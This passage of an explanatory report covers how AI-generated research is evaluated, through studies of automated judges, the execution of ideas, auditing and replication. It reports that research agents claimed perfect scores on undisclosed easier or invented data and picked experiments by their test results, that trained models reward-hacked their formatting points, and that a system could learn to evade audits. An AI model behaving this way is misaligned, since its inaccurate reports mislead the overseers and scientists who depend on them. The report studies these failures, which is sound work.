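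IdeaReward's most impressive result was matching experts' judgements on at least 98% of 50 pairs in which one idea came from a person and the other from a language model. But its training data included such pairs, so it may partly have learned to recognise machine-written text. In a more practical test, IdeaReward and GPT-5.5 each selected the best of seven generated ideas on each of 60 topics. Experts preferred IdeaReward's choice in 63% of cases where they had a preference, but the difference was not statistically significant.

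Automated judges are especially unreliable at recognising old ideas. Xin and colleagues gave four of them 50 ideas taken from existing papers, and each judge rated between 42% and 100% of the ideas as novel. One judge found the original paper for 80% of the ideas and still rated all 50 as novel.

### Carrying ideas out

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested what happens when researchers turn ideas into finished projects. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea about language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on experiments and a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the central method. Expert reviewers then scored the projects without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table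 compares these scores with those that other experts had given the written ideas alone. All scores are on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Ideas | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, on paper | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Human, carried out | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| AI, on paper | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| AI, carried out | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |

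The AI's ideas were rated higher than the human ideas as proposals, but their scores fell by 1.0 to 2.0 points once researchers had carried them out. The human ideas fell only on the overall score. Reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for code quality and for following the original idea, so poor execution doesn't explain the difference.

After execution, the human ideas scored higher on every measure, but with only 43 projects, none of these differences was statistically significant when each idea counted once. The AI ideas' scores had fallen more than the human ideas' scores, and this difference was significant on all four measures. Scores before execution only weakly predicted scores afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those rated most exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting after execution.

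Selection may explain part of the drop. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* points out that the AI system produced many candidates, while each human contributed one idea, so the AI's selected ideas probably owed more of their high scores to luck. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and the drop may be a different size for current ones. The final scores are still reviewers' opinions of a four-page paper.

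This method is too expensive to use on every output. At the study's rates of $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, each project cost about $2,700 before computing and reviews. Tong and colleagues' generator writes 32,000 ideas in one pass through its 4,000 training papers. Scientists could rate them all in about 1,600 hours if they worked at the pace of the large survey, where five hypotheses took about 15 minutes, but carrying them out at 103 hours each would take 3.3 million hours.

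A computer can run some experiments itself. The system in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* turns ideas for training language models into code, runs the experiments and measures whether performance improves. Within ten rounds, a search guided by these results found methods that clearly beat standard ones. With reinforcement learning on the same kind of feedback, the model settled on safe, simple ideas, which raised the average result but not the best one.

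Results from real experiments are harder to fake than predicted citations, but they can still mislead. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) warns that the best ideas in small experiments may fail at a larger scale or on other data. It also notes that its software could not carry out many promising ideas, which made the reward noisy. A generator trained on that reward could learn to propose whatever is easiest to program.

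An alternative that takes fewer resources is to predict experimental results instead of citations. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas with known results on the same benchmark, a standard test for comparing methods. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to pick the idea that had scored higher. Shown each pair in both orders, it chose correctly both times in 77.1% of cases, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 and 25% for guessing.

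All the training pairs came from language research. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the same model scored 46%, about the same as GPT-5. Benchmarks also exist mainly in computing. Researchers rarely publish their complete failures, so the model had few examples of hopeless ideas to learn from.

Mule and colleagues also tried to train models to explain their choices, which led to a small case of reward hacking. One model stopped giving reasons but still received the points for correct formatting. When the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated the same few sentences before answering. Another model's explanations shrank to claims such as one idea being "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Despite giving such poor reasons, that model had the highest accuracy on a test set that another team had built.

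### Auditing the research process

A finished paper may not show how an AI system got its results. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that plan experiments, run them and write papers. The researchers invented a task that neither system could have seen before, which was to work out a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so no honest method should have scored much above 80% or 70% respectively.

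The AI Scientist v2 reported a perfect score in three of its 20 runs. It had sometimes used only part of the data or made up an easier dataset, and its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and did not disclose it in either. The researchers found no evidence that either system had trained on the test data.

The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory both used test results to decide which experiments to report. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments and swapped the test results, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the swap, but chose it in 49% of trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory chose it in 1% of trials before the swap and 10% afterwards.

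When a system picks the method with the best test result, that result overstates how well the method works, just as the top score among several drafts overstates how good that draft is. Suppose five methods each give the right answer 70% of the time, and a system tests each on a different set of 1,000 examples. The best of the five results will be about 1.7 percentage points too high on average. The error will be larger if the system tries hundreds of methods.

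Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to find such faults. Given only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. With the code and the records of each run, it was right 74% of the time. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the code and records for research done by AI. Requiring these records would also expose the invented results in abstracts written by citation-trained generators, because no experiment would have been recorded.

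An automated audit of this quality can only suggest where people should look. It caught 78% of the faults but raised false alarms about 30% of the sound projects. If one paper in ten had a particular fault, only about 22% of the papers flagged for it would have it. The two systems and the auditing model date from 2025, so current ones may do better. But an audit would still miss faults that leave no trace in the records, and a system rewarded for passing audits might learn to produce such faults.

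### Replication and machine-checked proof

Repeating an experiment tests a published finding more directly than reading the paper does. Suppose half of all findings in a field are true, and a repeat study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If success means a statistically significant result in the same direction, a false finding passes about 2.5% of the time. A success raises the probability that the finding is true from 50% to 97%, while a failure lowers it to 17%. Replication is therefore strong evidence of whether a finding is true, especially when it succeeds, but it can't show whether the finding was worth knowing.

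Mathematics allows a stricter test, because software can check every step of a formal proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof solves half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

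The software confirmed that the proof was correct, but the problem was known to be important only because mathematicians had chosen it long before. The software would also accept a correct proof of a trivial statement, so a system rewarded for every verified theorem could produce millions of true statements that nobody needs.

People also had to judge the parts that the software could not. A committee of five outside experts accepted the result in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues said that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit. Citation counts can therefore be misleading even when a proof is correct.

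### Limits on quantity

When checking can't keep up with production, institutions can limit how much they have to check, as STOC does with its cap of five submissions per author. The conference also publishes the submissions with their authors' names and requires a video of an author explaining the work. Submissions still rose, partly because the cap doesn't limit how many authors can submit.

A similar limit could make it harder to build a career by publishing many papers. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) discusses a proposal from a group of theoretical computer science faculty. They want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well candidates understand them.

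If 100 applicants each had 20 recent papers, a committee would have 2,000 papers to read and would probably count them instead. If each applicant submitted only three, ten readers could divide the 300 papers between them. A candidate could still generate 50 papers and submit the three that look most impressive, but would have to explain them to the committee.
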